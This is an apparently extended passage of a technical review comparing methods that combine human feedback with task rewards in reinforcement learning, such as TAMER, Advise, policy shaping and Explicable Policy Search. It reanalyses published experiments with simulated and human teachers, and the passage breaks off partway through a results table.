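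Much of this work builds on a comparison that used recordings of real trainers. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) started from TAMER, a method in which a trainer watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. A TAMER agent learns to predict how strongly the trainer would approve of action a in state s, written Ĥ(s, a), and takes the action with the highest Ĥ. Knox and Stone saw the task reward as flawless but containing little information, so they looked for a way to combine it with the trainer's richer but flawed signals.

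Knox and Stone tested on mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. It loses a point at each time step until it reaches the top. From 19 people who had trained agents on this task, they picked one whose Ĥ's performance was about average and the one whose Ĥ performed best. They froze both models and tried eight ways of giving them to an agent that was learning from the task reward with Sarsa. The table shows results for agents that started with low Q-values, using the best setting they found for each method, and β is a weight.

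| How the agent used Ĥ | Total reward over 500 episodes, compared with Sarsa alone |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping: add βĤ to every reward, shrinking β over time | Better |
| Extra input: give Ĥ to the learner as one more feature | Worse |
| Starting values: set the initial Q-values to match Ĥ | Little or no better |
| Q augmentation: add βĤ to the Q-values whenever the agent uses them | Better |
| Extra action: add "do what Ĥ favours" to the list of actions | Better with the best trainer, much worse with the average one |
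| Action biasing: add βĤ to the Q-values only when choosing an action, shrinking β over time | Best |
| Control sharing: let Ĥ choose the action with probability β, shrinking β over time | Second best |
| Potential: turn the highest Ĥ in each state into a potential | Little effect |

Action biasing is closely related to policy shaping. If the agent chose actions by softmax at temperature T, adding βĤ to its Q-values would multiply its policy by exp(βĤ/T). Knox and Stone's agents instead took the action with the highest total most of the time and a random action otherwise, so the match is only approximate. Knox and Stone took the weak result for potentials to suggest that a trainer's approval indicates which action is better in a given state, but little about which states are better to be in.

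The low starting values mattered a great deal. Sarsa alone learned best when its Q-values started too high, because it then tried everything. But high starting values work against a trainer's advice. The agent tries the recommended actions first and lowers their values when they turn out to be worth less than it had assumed, while the actions the trainer advised against keep their inflated values.

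Almost all the combinations that had finished ahead of Sarsa alone after 500 episodes were still ahead when Knox and Stone gave Sarsa alone twice as many episodes, so the gains did not come only from faster early learning.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the four methods that had worked and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They also varied β, since a designer wouldn't know the best value for a new task in advance. Action biasing and control sharing outperformed the other two methods on both tasks and over a wider range of weights. Reward shaping made no significant difference to the cart-pole agent even at its best weight. Knox and Stone concluded that it is better to influence which actions the agent tries and leave its value updates alone. A shaped reward influences exploration only indirectly, by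 changing the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth.

A frozen Ĥ makes the same mistakes every time the agent returns to a state, so these trainers were not randomly noisy. The agent was protected because β shrank. Knox and Stone wanted the trainer's influence to fade so that the task reward alone would decide the final policy. Bad advice can then slow learning but shouldn't change its result.

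### Advise in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in two small games. In Pac-Man, played on a five-by-five grid, the character had to eat two food pellets and avoid one ghost. In Frogger, played on a four-by-four grid, a frog had to cross a road with two cars and two water hazards. A win added 500 points, a loss subtracted 500 and each time step subtracted 1.

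A person labelled the optimal action in every state, and a program used these labels to simulate a teacher. After each of the agent's actions, the program gave feedback with probability L, the likelihood. The feedback was correct with probability C, the consistency.

The three rival methods needed numerical feedback, so Griffith and colleagues turned a "right" into a reward r_h and a "wrong" into −r_h. An influence value B rose by 1 whenever an action received a label and fell by 0.001 on every other time step. Reward shaping added B times the stored feedback to the task reward, and action biasing added the same product to the Q-value when choosing an action. Control sharing used B, capped at 1, as the probability of choosing the action with the best feedback.

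All the agents learned from the task reward with Bayesian Q-learning. Griffith and colleagues ran each combination 500 times for 300 episodes and measured the total reward the agent collected across all episodes, so the scores reflect both how fast it learned and how well it played by the end. They express each score as a share of the maximum possible reward, relative to Bayesian Q-learning without a teacher. A score of 0 means the teacher made no difference, and a negative score means the agent would have done better without her.

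| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Ideal | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Reduced consistency (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| Reduced consistency | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
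| Reduced frequency | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Moderate | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The published table mistakenly swaps the L and C values for two conditions, and they are corrected here. It gives L = 0.1 and C = 1 for "reduced consistency", and L = 1 and C = 0.55 for "reduced frequency", but the text and the learning curves in the proceedings version define them the other way round. The column names are right, because the text cites the column containing −2.87 as the most extreme case of reduced consistency.

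Advise has the highest average in six of the eight rows, and with ideal feedback it leads the other methods by a large margin. But in the moderate Pac-Man test, action biasing scored 0.25 and Advise 0.13, and even reward shaping did slightly better than Advise. Griffith and colleagues explain that action biasing gives feedback more influence than it should have. Because the labels in this test were frequent and mostly correct, the extra influence pushed Pac-Man towards the goal. Action biasing was also slightly ahead in Frogger with reduced consistency, but that difference is well within the spread between runs.

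Griffith and colleagues describe Advise as robust because it never fell far below zero. In the reduced-consistency tests, this means that it did no harm, but it also gained almost nothing from the feedback. Advise correctly gave this feedback little weight, because it was weak evidence. At C = 0.55, a hundred labels for an action contain on average ten more correct labels than incorrect ones, which gives odds of only about 7 to 1, lower than the odds from two correct labels at C = 0.8.

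Control sharing had no such protection. Each label raised B by 1, so a single label was enough to let the feedback determine the agent's next choice in that state, even though 45% of the labels were wrong. This probably explains much of the −2.87.

Reward shaping added rewards that were not potential-based, so an agent could gain reward by going round in a loop. In Frogger, the frog got into infinite loops when feedback was imperfect and r_h was above 1, so Griffith and colleagues had to keep r_h at 1. In Pac-Man, the character moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the approaching ghost drove it away.

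### Rivals tuned for a perfect teacher

Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the true value of C in every test. They chose the other methods' settings in the ideal case, trying r_h at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and kept them when the feedback got worse. Advise therefore had an accurate description of each teacher, while the other methods were always set up for a perfect one. They acknowledge that other settings might have suited the harder cases better.

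They tested action biasing with r_h set to 0, 500 and 1,000. In Pac-Man, a value of 1,000 improved learning when feedback was moderate but made it much worse than having no teacher when consistency fell to 0.55. At that consistency the best value was 0, which means ignoring the teacher. An agent that did so would score 0 by definition, about the same as Advise's −0.01. So the largest gap between Advise and action biasing under poor feedback comes from a value of r_h that a designer who knew the teacher's error rate would not have used.

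The result still matters despite this. A designer who knows that C is 0.55 knows exactly how to set up Advise, but not what r_h should be. She would have to find r_h by trial and error, perhaps again for each game.

Griffith and colleagues also tested a larger version of Frogger, with a six-by-six grid, four cars and 33,360 states that the simulated teacher could label. They kept all the settings from the small game, used moderate feedback and ran each method 160 times for 50,000 episodes. Advise still learned faster than Bayesian Q-learning alone, but the other three methods now made hardly any difference.

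They had failed because influence decayed too quickly. If B rises by 1 with each label and falls by 0.001 at each step without one, the influence of one label is gone after 1,000 steps. In a game with tens of thousands of states, the agent may well not return to a state before then. A designer could slow the decay, but the right rate, unlike the meaning of C, depends on the size of the game.

### When the estimate of reliability is wrong

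Nobody knows a real teacher's consistency, C, exactly, so Griffith and colleagues ran Advise with a teacher whose true consistency was 0.8 and likelihood 0.5, and set the algorithm's estimate of C to 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned about as fast as it would have without a teacher. With an estimate of 1.0, it learned slightly faster than with the correct value.

This is less surprising given how Advise uses C. As long as the estimate of C is above one half, changing it affects how heavily the labels are weighted relative to the task reward, but not which action they favour. An estimate of 0.55 gives each label about a seventh of the weight, on a logarithmic scale, that it has at 0.8. The estimate therefore acts as a mixing weight, and weighting the teacher more heavily happened to work better in these two games.

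An estimate close to 1 is riskier when the teacher seldom gives feedback. If the first label for the best action is a mistaken "wrong", the agent treats it as almost certainly correct and stops taking that action. When labels are frequent, the agent soon returns to the best action because the alternatives get "wrong" labels too, but when labels are rare, it may keep taking a worse action for a long time.

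The proceedings version recommends the closest overestimate of C. In a later, shorter version of the paper, Griffith and colleagues instead recommend an estimate as close to the true value as possible. The later advice seems safer, or at least relies less on results from two small games with plenty of feedback.

### Adjusting the teacher's influence during training

An agent could also revise the teacher's influence as it learns. Knox and Stone recorded where the trainer had recently given feedback, raised β in similar states, and let it decay elsewhere. This let a trainer step in partway through learning. However, the method raises β after recent feedback even if that feedback is wrong.

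Knox and Stone also describe Sridharan's method, which sets β according to how well the trainer's policy agrees with the agent's own, with more agreement giving the trainer more influence. This seems a reasonable way to detect noise once the agent has learned something, but it gives the trainer the least influence when the two disagree most, whichever of them is right.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose among whole methods. It had four available: action biasing, control sharing, reward shaping and Q augmentation. Each method i has a weight w_i, and before each episode the agent picks a method with probability proportional to exp(5w_i). It plays the episode, notes the task return R, and updates every weight by

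w_i ← w_i + τ × s_i × (R − w_i),

where τ is a learning rate. The share s_i is large if method i would probably have taken the same actions as the method the agent used. One episode therefore provides evidence about all four methods, and the agent doesn't have to try each of them separately every time.

Yu and colleagues tested this in cart-pole and in Pac-Man, with a Pac-Man grid the same size as Griffith and colleagues'. They averaged results over 20 runs, each with 30,000 episodes in Pac-Man or 2,000 in cart-pole. In Pac-Man, with C = 0.8 and advice on one step in ten, the adaptive agent converged faster than any agent that used a single method. With advice on one step in a hundred, the methods hardly differed. In cart-pole, advice this rare still helped all of them learn faster than ordinary Q-learning.

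At L = 1 and C = 0.55 in Pac-Man, action biasing and control sharing did nearly as well as the adaptive agent. At the same values, Griffith and colleagues found that both methods hurt performance, and that control sharing hurt it dramatically.

The two simulated teachers gave different kinds of information, however. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, distinguish feedback, which concerns an action the agent has taken, from guidance, which concerns what it should do next. Griffith and colleagues' teacher gave feedback on one action. Yu and colleagues' teacher gave guidance by naming the best of the available actions. Pac-Man has four actions, so random guidance would be correct a quarter of the time, and a teacher who is correct 55% of the time is quite informative. If the teacher's mistakes are spread evenly over the other three actions, each recommendation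 favours the best action over any other by odds of 3.7 to 1. Feedback of "right" or "wrong" with C = 0.55 shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.2. Yu and colleagues also ran far more episodes and used a smaller r_h, so the results needn't contradict each other.

Cart-pole has only two actions, left and right, so C = 0.5 makes the guidance random. With such guidance at every step, control sharing never converged, and the other three single methods did far worse than ordinary Q-learning. An agent using Advise would have ignored this teacher if it had been given the teacher's consistency, but Yu and colleagues did not include Advise in their comparison.

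When C was raised to 0.51, reward shaping did slightly better than ordinary Q-learning. With r_h = 10 and full influence, reward shaping adds 10 points when the agent follows the recommendation and subtracts 10 when it doesn't. Because the recommendation is correct 51% of the time, the better action gets an average bonus of 0.2. That is small compared with the task reward of 1 point per step, but a learning algorithm can detect it over many thousands of steps.

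Action biasing and control sharing can't benefit in the same way in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Both use the current recommendation to choose the current action, so a wrong recommendation leads directly to a wrong move. They don't act on the balance of earlier recommendations, as Advise does with its labels. When errors were common, both methods did far worse than reward shaping and Q augmentation. Yu and colleagues suggest that Knox and Stone's preference for influencing action selection may hold only if the teacher makes few mistakes.

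With r_h raised to 100, a few errors in the feedback badly hurt both reward shaping and Q augmentation.

So the methods' ranking depends on the teacher's error rate, the kind of advice and the size of its numerical values. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed work from 2010 to 2019 and concluded that it was still unclear which kind of method is least sensitive to poor feedback. Adaptive methods don't remove the problem, because a signal that changes during training can disrupt learning. In 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* still lists the relationship between adaptation speed and learning stability as unresolved.

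### Errors that do not average out

In another test, Yu and colleagues added ordinary Q-learning to the adaptive agent's options and then, from episode 200, made all four teacher-based methods give wrong guidance. The agent detected the drop in its returns and adapted. Task returns can therefore reveal when a teacher becomes wrong everywhere. They are less informative about a teacher who is wrong at a single junction, because an episode's return also reflects everything she got right. If the teacher wants something other than the task reward, an agent that adapts this way will also tend to discard her advice as if it were faulty.

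Yu and colleagues' simulated teacher also had an unintended flaw. It used only one of the many ways to win at Pac-Man, so it marked good moves as bad whenever they belonged to a different winning strategy. For example, it seldom recommended moving towards the ghost, which is sometimes the quickest way to reach food. Real people, who could approve of several strategies, got better results. C did not account for this flaw, since even a perfectly consistent simulated teacher would have had it.

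The errors built into these experiments are all random, and no reported setting of C is below 0.5. A teacher who is always wrong in a fifth of states and always right elsewhere would have an average C of 0.8, the same as a teacher who errs at random 20% of the time. If each gave 25 labels for one action in every state, most of the labels would be wrong in one state in five for the first teacher and in about one state in 2,700 for the second.

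## Simulated observers with wrong beliefs

A simulated observer can also be wrong in a consistent way. The experimenter gives a program a false transition function, works out what a roughly sensible agent would do if that function were true, and has the program judge the real agent by that standard. Gong and Zhang tested both Explicable Policy Search and policy shaping with observers of this kind in four small landscapes. This experiment is the source of their evidence that policy shaping breaks down when human feedback and task rewards disagree sharply.

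### Four landscapes

Each landscape is a seven-by-seven square in which the agent can stand at any point. The agent starts in the upper left corner and picks a speed and direction at each step, and random noise disturbs every move. The agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for falling into a pit. It also loses a point per step and earns a reward for moving towards the goal.

| Domain | Layout | What is true | What the observer believes |
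|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal in the upper right corner, with a pit near the direct route | The agent moves equally reliably everywhere | The agent is likely to fall in if it goes near the pit |
| 2 | The same, with the pit one block lower, so the agent can pass on either side | As in domain 1 | As in domain 1 |
| 3 | Goal in the lower right corner. An icy road runs along the top, with a pit at its far end, and a sandy road runs down the left. The ground between them is impassable | The agent handles ice well and easily gets stuck on sand | The agent slips on ice and handles sand well |
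| 4 | As in domain 3 | The agent handles ice well and is slow on sand | As in domain 3 |

The trap and slow versions of the two-route problem are based on Domains 3 and 4. In all four domains, the observer has the same reward function as the designer. Gong and Zhang argue that this simplification shouldn't affect the results, because the surrogate can represent a different reward as easily as a false belief. That is reasonable for the surrogate, but the experiment never tests an observer who knows the facts and wants something different from what the designer wants.

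The experiment compared four agents. The first used soft actor-critic to maximise only the task reward. The second learned only from the observer's comparisons, using the method of Christiano and colleagues. The third, the policy-shaping agent, multiplied policies learned in these two ways. The fourth used Explicable Policy Search. The table gives the average return over 100 runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

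| Domain | Task reward only | Explicable Policy Search | Policy shaping | Comparisons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.46 (1.53) | 95.53 (1.88) | 93.91 (3.55) | 74.51 (29.92) |
| 2 | 95.65 (1.98) | 94.07 (2.43) | 95.55 (3.17) | 23.28 (43.71) |
| 3 | 94.47 (2.77) | 96.80 (1.16) | −178.76 (63.88) | −50.76 (56.49) |
| 4 | 93.27 (2.03) | 92.37 (1.80) | 90.11 (14.79) | 26.52 (49.02) |

Domain 3 accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two combined methods. Across the other three domains, Explicable Policy Search averaged 93.99 and policy shaping 93.19, and in domain 2 policy shaping scored about 1.5 points higher. Policy shaping's large spread in domain 4 suggests that a few runs there went badly.

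Differences of a point or two in this table probably mean little. In domain 3, Explicable Policy Search earned 2.33 points more than the agent that maximised only task reward. A fully trained task-only agent should score at least as high as Explicable Policy Search, so imperfect training can evidently shift a result by that much.

### Same observer, opposite choices

Explicable Policy Search worked as its designers hoped in domains 3 and 4. The observer expected the agent to take the sandy road in both. In domain 3 the agent took the icy road instead, because the sand would have greatly reduced its task reward. In domain 4 it took the sandy road and earned 0.90 points less than the task-only agent. The difference in its choices therefore came from the task reward, as in the worked example with λ = 4.

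In the first two domains, the explicable agent found a compromise. It made a detour around the pit, losing 1.93 points in domain 1 and 1.58 in domain 2, while the task-only agent took the shortest path past the pit. Gong and Zhang describe the detours as new behaviours, different from both the task-optimal path and the one the observer expected.

In a control experiment, the agent trained again with the observers' false beliefs removed. It behaved like the task-only agent in all four domains and perhaps learned slightly faster, since accurate feedback pointed it in the right direction. This fits the earlier derivation, in which a surrogate reward from a well-informed observer with the designer's goals only rescales the task reward. It also suggests that adding an extra reward probably did not by itself cause the detours in domains 1 and 2.

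Gong and Zhang also varied λ from 0 to 3 and drew the resulting paths. In every domain, raising λ moved the path from close to the task-only agent's to close to the one the observer expected. In domain 3, that means moving towards the sand. So Explicable Policy Search can fail there too if the designer sets λ too high, although the drawings don't show how much return the agent loses at each value of λ.

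### What the explicability scores measure

Gong and Zhang report that Explicable Policy Search had the highest explicability in every domain. Their scores are hard to interpret because they define explicability as the negative of a KL divergence, which cannot be above zero, yet most of the published scores are around 90. Gong's dissertation doesn't resolve this, because its explicability table repeats the returns digit for digit.

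The scores follow the returns closely and never exceed them, possibly because each published score is the return plus an explicability term, perhaps multiplied by λ. If so, subtracting the return from the score gives that term. The next table shows each published score, with the difference in brackets.

| Domain | Task reward only | Explicable Policy Search | Policy shaping | Comparisons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
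| 1 | 92.57 (−4.89) | 94.87 (−0.66) | 89.17 (−4.74) | 73.01 (−1.50) |
| 2 | 91.00 (−4.65) | 92.10 (−1.97) | 90.66 (−4.89) | 20.94 (−2.34) |
| 3 | 91.88 (−2.59) | 94.72 (−2.08) | −181.46 (−2.70) | −50.79 (−0.03) |
| 4 | 90.77 (−2.50) | 92.17 (−0.20) | 90.11 (0.00) | 26.49 (−0.03) |

The numbers in brackets look much more like explicability. The task-only agent, which ignored the observer, does poorly in every domain, and the agents that followed the observer's expectation are close to zero in domain 4. On this reading, Explicable Policy Search was the most explicable method in domains 1 and 2. In domain 4, policy shaping was slightly more explicable but earned about two points less, a different compromise that isn't obviously worse.

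This reading is a guess, and one entry seems to contradict it. The comparisons-only agent scores −0.03 in domain 3, which would make it almost perfectly explicable, but its poor return suggests that it often got stuck. An observer who thinks the agent handles sand well should find that surprising. The returns are therefore more reliable evidence.

### Why policy shaping failed in domain 3

Gong and Zhang attribute the failure to the tie that results from multiplying two opposed policies. But a tie at the fork doesn't explain the size of the loss. If the agent had tossed a coin and then followed either the task-only policy or the comparisons-only policy, it would have averaged about 22. It returned −178.76, 128 points below the worse of those two policies.

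The agent could do worse than either policy alone because it multiplies the two at every step. If the observer's policy leads the agent onto the sand, the task policy then favours turning back while the observer's policy favours pressing on. An agent that follows their product may do neither, whereas either policy alone would keep it moving. This would resemble the attractors that Laroche and colleagues found. It would also explain the good result in domain 4, where both policies can favour driving on once the agent is well along the sandy road. But Gong and Zhang say only that the agent got stuck in domain 3, so other explanations are possible.

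The size of the loss also depends on how long the experimenters let a stuck agent run. Each step subtracts a point from the return, so a longer run would have lowered it further even if the agent behaved no worse.

#### An uneven comparison

The comparison was also uneven because only one of the two methods was tuned. Gong and Zhang set λ by hand for each domain, between 2.0 and 2.8, and describe it as "tuned manually to show the different behaviors compared to the baselines". Policy shaping had no weight to tune. If the observer's policy had too much influence in domain 3, a smaller exponent on it might have kept the agent on the ice.

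The observer's policy was also poor. The agent that learned from comparisons alone did badly everywhere, with standard deviations of about 30 to 56 points. Gong and Zhang explain that learning from comparisons is difficult when rewards are sparse or delayed, because the agent can't easily tell which of its actions mattered. They also found a lot of uncertainty in the learned surrogate, and considered it a poor guide on its own but useful when added to the task reward, which is how Explicable Policy Search used it. Policy shaping first had to turn the feedback into a complete policy, and any mistakes in that policy carried over into the product of the two policies.

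Advise is partly protected against this because its estimate of C limits the influence of unreliable feedback. The version of policy shaping in this experiment had no such estimate. A policy learned from comparisons can give high probability to wrong actions even when the underlying reward is very uncertain.

These causes are separable, and none of the necessary experiments looks expensive in a landscape this small.

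| Change to the experiment | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Give the observer's policy an exponent and tune it for each domain | Whether the missing weight caused the failure |
| Use one λ for all four domains | Whether the surrogate method needs its hand tuning |
| Replace the learned observer's policy with the exact one, computed from the simulated observer's model | Whether the weak preference learner caused the failure |
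| Run policy shaping with the false beliefs removed | Whether it fails in domain 3 even without disagreement |
| Let the agent choose among a few discrete directions | Whether multiplying bell curves steered it towards ground that neither policy favoured |
| Make the task policy soft-optimal at one fixed temperature | Whether the product fails because it has lost the size of the difference between roads |
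| Vary the sand gradually from slow to impassable | How large the loss must be before the product fails |

The fourth change would be especially informative, because if policy shaping also got stuck with a well-informed observer, disagreement could not be the reason. Gong and Zhang already built the landscapes without false beliefs, but they report results there only for Explicable Policy Search and the task-only agent.

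If policy shaping still failed after all the repairs, the case against it would be much stronger, because the remaining difference would be that it plans for the two goals separately. Separate planning can cause errors even with perfect policies, as the street example showed. The experiment shows that one unweighted version of policy shaping, with a poorly learned policy for the observer, failed badly in one landscape, but not that the method is "fundamentally ill-posed".

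The same laboratory's 2025 work on constraints, by Hanni and colleagues, doesn't fill the gap. It included no policy-shaping agent, and it took the surrogate as given, so its results don't show how well an agent learns the surrogate from a mistaken observer.

### Separating what she wants from what she believes

Explicable Policy Search keeps the observer's mistakes because it aims to match her expectations. Other researchers have tried to remove the mistakes and recover what she wants. Their experiments show how badly an agent can err if it treats a false belief as a preference.

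Gong describes a method of this kind, GeReL, which he and Zhang published in 2020. The observer rates demonstrations, and the agent infers her reward and her beliefs about its actions together. It assumes that she has an expected policy π and gives a demonstration of n steps the rating

γ_max × [π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_n|s_n)]^(1/n),

where γ_max is the highest possible rating. The expression in brackets, raised to the power 1/n, is the geometric mean of the probabilities she gave to the agent's actions. A demonstration full of expected actions therefore gets a high rating whatever its length.

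Gong tested GeReL on a grid of 49 squares, with a desirable square in one corner and an undesirable one in another. One simulated observer thought that "up" moved the agent down and "down" moved it up. If she wants the agent at the top, she gives high ratings to "down", because she thinks it leads there. An agent that assumes she understands the controls will conclude that she likes the bottom of the grid. A second observer had all four directions mixed up.

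The table compares GeReL with a version that assumes the observer's beliefs are correct, and with two methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. One of these two methods, SERD, also learns beliefs, and Gong adapted it to use ratings. The reward error is the distance between the learned and true rewards, and the policy error is the KL divergence between the learned and true expected policies.

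| Method | Learns beliefs? | Reward error, up and down swapped | Policy error, up and down swapped | Reward error, all directions mixed | Policy error, all directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | Yes | 12.17 | 0.11 | 12.61 | 0.23 |
| SERD, adapted | Yes | 16.43 | 0.47 | 17.62 | 0.63 |
| GeReL with beliefs assumed correct | No | 26.72 | 1.46 | 23.96 | 1.43 |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | No | 23.32 | 1.68 | 28.02 | 1.55 |

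When the simulated observer believed that up and down were swapped, the methods that assumed correct beliefs moved towards the opposite of the true reward as they learned. GeReL roughly halved the error but didn't eliminate it. The test favours GeReL in one respect, because the simulated observer produced ratings in just the way GeReL assumes. The observer's beliefs also never change, however often "up" moves the agent upwards. That seems unlikely for a mistake this obvious, though more plausible for a vague fear of ice.

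#### The ice and sand again

Gong's dissertation also includes PrefBias, a method for pairwise comparisons. It models the probability of a clip as the product of how likely the observer thinks the clip's events are and the exponential of the clip's total reward. Neural networks represent both the observer's reward and her beliefs. To choose actions, PrefBias uses the learned reward with the true dynamics and discards the observer's beliefs.

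One of the test tasks has an icy corridor and a sandy one. As in domain 3, the icy route is better, but the observer wrongly believes the agent should avoid it. Gong compared PrefBias with PEBBLE, a more recent preference learner than the one in the policy-shaping comparison. PEBBLE found nearly the best route while exploring, but its returns then fell because the reward it had learned from the observer led it to avoid ice. With 800 comparisons, PrefBias recovered the icy route and matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. It also matched soft actor-critic in a task with a pit, where PEBBLE took an unnecessary detour.

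The results were less clear in three harder simulations. In a lunar-landing game with a wind that the observer didn't know about, neither PrefBias nor PEBBLE matched the agent with the true reward. PrefBias did much better than PEBBLE with a one-legged hopping robot, though its results varied a lot. With a running robot, it also came closer than PEBBLE to matching the true-reward agent. PrefBias worked better when it started by assuming that the observer's beliefs resembled the true dynamics than when it started from a random guess.

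Taking a longer path to please a mistaken observer counts as an error in these tests, but Gong and Zhang count it as a success in domains 1, 2 and 4 of the explicability experiments. Gong attributes the difference to the fact that nobody is watching the PrefBias agent when it carries out the task. The same comparisons can therefore call for different behaviour, depending on whether the observer will see that behaviour and could be surprised by it.

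#### Using tasks with a known goal

Learning beliefs and preferences together doesn't remove the ambiguity between them, and Gong notes that every solution he knows of relies on assumptions built in at the start.

A designer can reduce this ambiguity by watching the observer do tasks whose goal is known. Suppose the observer steers the delivery robot in a game that rewards only fast delivery. If she still avoids the ice, she presumably thinks it is slow or dangerous, since the game gives her no other reason to avoid it. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) applies this idea. Its method first uses tasks with known rewards to learn what a person believes her actions do, then uses those beliefs to interpret her actions on new tasks.

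They assume that she acts according to a soft-optimal policy for the transition function she believes in. Her actions then depend on Q-values, and the Q-values depend on her beliefs. The method looks for Q-values and beliefs that minimise

−Σ log π(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)².

The first sum runs over the actions she took and is small if the model would have predicted them. In the second sum, δ measures how far each Q-value is from the value that her supposed beliefs and the known reward imply. The weight ρ sets how strictly these two values must agree.

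One task isn't enough to learn what a person believes her actions do. If she always heads for the same place, a model in which she thinks every action takes her straight there would explain everything she does. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different rewards. They also tried restricting her beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce, so she might confuse left with right but not expect the robot to fly. Both measures made the learned beliefs more accurate in a simulated grid world.

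They then tested whether this helps an agent learn what someone wants, using ten random tasks, each repeated ten times. The simulated people acted sensibly given their false beliefs. Inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover their rewards when it assumed they understood the true dynamics, but learned accurate rewards when it used the beliefs the new method had inferred. In a study with 12 people playing a lunar-landing game, the learned beliefs also explained the players' actions better than the true dynamics did.

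Knowing someone's beliefs allows another kind of combination, which keeps her goal but corrects her actions. Reddy and colleagues predict where a player thinks her action will take the spacecraft, then choose the action that will actually take it there. This method doesn't require weighting her input against a task reward, but it does require her to steer. A person who only compares clips provides much less information.

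### When no single reward will do

Recovering the observer's reward doesn't always solve the problem, because she may have chosen it based on a false belief. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give an example with two switches. One takes an agent to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the agent's supervisor believes the reverse. She would therefore think that any reward that leads the agent to safety makes it press the wrong switch, and any reward she would approve leads it to danger.

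This example proves that sometimes no reward function produces the behaviour a person wants both in her model and in reality. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. The result is still a problem for methods that look for one "true" human reward, and it applies to designers as well as observers. Explicable Policy Search relies on the task reward to override a dangerous expectation, which won't work if the designer wrote that reward under the same false belief.

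Mechergui and Sreedharan treat the reward as a clue to the outcomes expected by the person who wrote it. They write an expectation as a limit on how often the agent may visit a set of states, such as "never" for a puddle or "more than zero" for a goal. Their algorithm uses the reward to work out which policies would be optimal if her beliefs were correct. She may want to forbid any state that none of these policies visits, and any state that they all visit may be one of her goals. The algorithm then looks for a policy that satisfies all these possible wishes in the real environment. If it can't find one, it asks her about the states that prevent this and tries again.

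The algorithm was tested in five kinds of grid world, with four sizes of each kind and five random versions of each size. The simulated person had wrong beliefs about things like obstacles, doors or a moving walkway. The comparison method was a simplified form of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about a true reward and asks no questions. The table shows averages for the largest grid of each kind.

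| Grid world | Size | Questions asked | Time in seconds | Expectations violated by inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.42 |

By construction, the new algorithm never returns a policy that violates an expectation, and a dozen questions is few for a grid of 121 squares. Another method that asks questions solved none of the problems within its 30-minute limit. But the simulated person answered every question correctly, and the algorithm already had an exact copy of her beliefs. Learning those beliefs is the hard part in the other experiments. The comparison with inverse reward design is also somewhat one-sided, because a few answers would have helped that method too.

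The switches also show a problem with explicability, which can favor the dangerous action when the supervisor's beliefs are wrong. Suppose she is 99% sure that the agent will press switch A, and 99% sure that A leads to safety and B to danger. In fact, A leads to danger and B to safety. If she sees both the switch and the result, pressing A has an explicability of log(0.99 × 0.01), or about −4.6, because only the result surprises her. Pressing B scores log(0.01 × 0.01), or about −9.2, because both the action and the result surprise her. An agent that maximized only explicability would therefore press A.

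If the supervisor sees only where the agent ends up, the order of the scores reverses. She expects it to reach safety with a probability of about 0.98, so pressing B scores −0.02 and pressing A about −3.9. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that the calculation depends on what the observer can see. Mechergui and Sreedharan define expectations by the states the agent reaches, so their agent would press B even if the supervisor could see it reach for what she thinks is the wrong switch.

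## Experiments with people

A simulated observer has exactly the beliefs the experimenter gave it and answers in exactly the form the algorithm assumes. Real people may stay silent, praise an agent to encourage it, or give up in annoyance. Experiments with people are much smaller than simulations because one training run can take over an hour. Most also involve little conflict between the person and the task reward.

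### Human teachers in Pac-Man

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise only with simulated teachers. Two years later, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) gave the algorithm labels from 26 campus volunteers. Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes, then watched five-minute videos of games the experimenters had played. Pac-Man paused after every move so the volunteer could press one key for "correct action" or another for "bad action". Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in the results came from the labels rather than from which moves each person saw.

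A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games on each of two boards, multiplying its policy at every move by the one it derived from a volunteer's labels. Cederborg and colleagues assumed a feedback consistency of 0.7 for every volunteer instead of measuring it. The agent eventually learns to play these boards well even without a teacher, so they compared average scores over all 1,000 games, which mostly reflect how fast it learned.

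| Source of the labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
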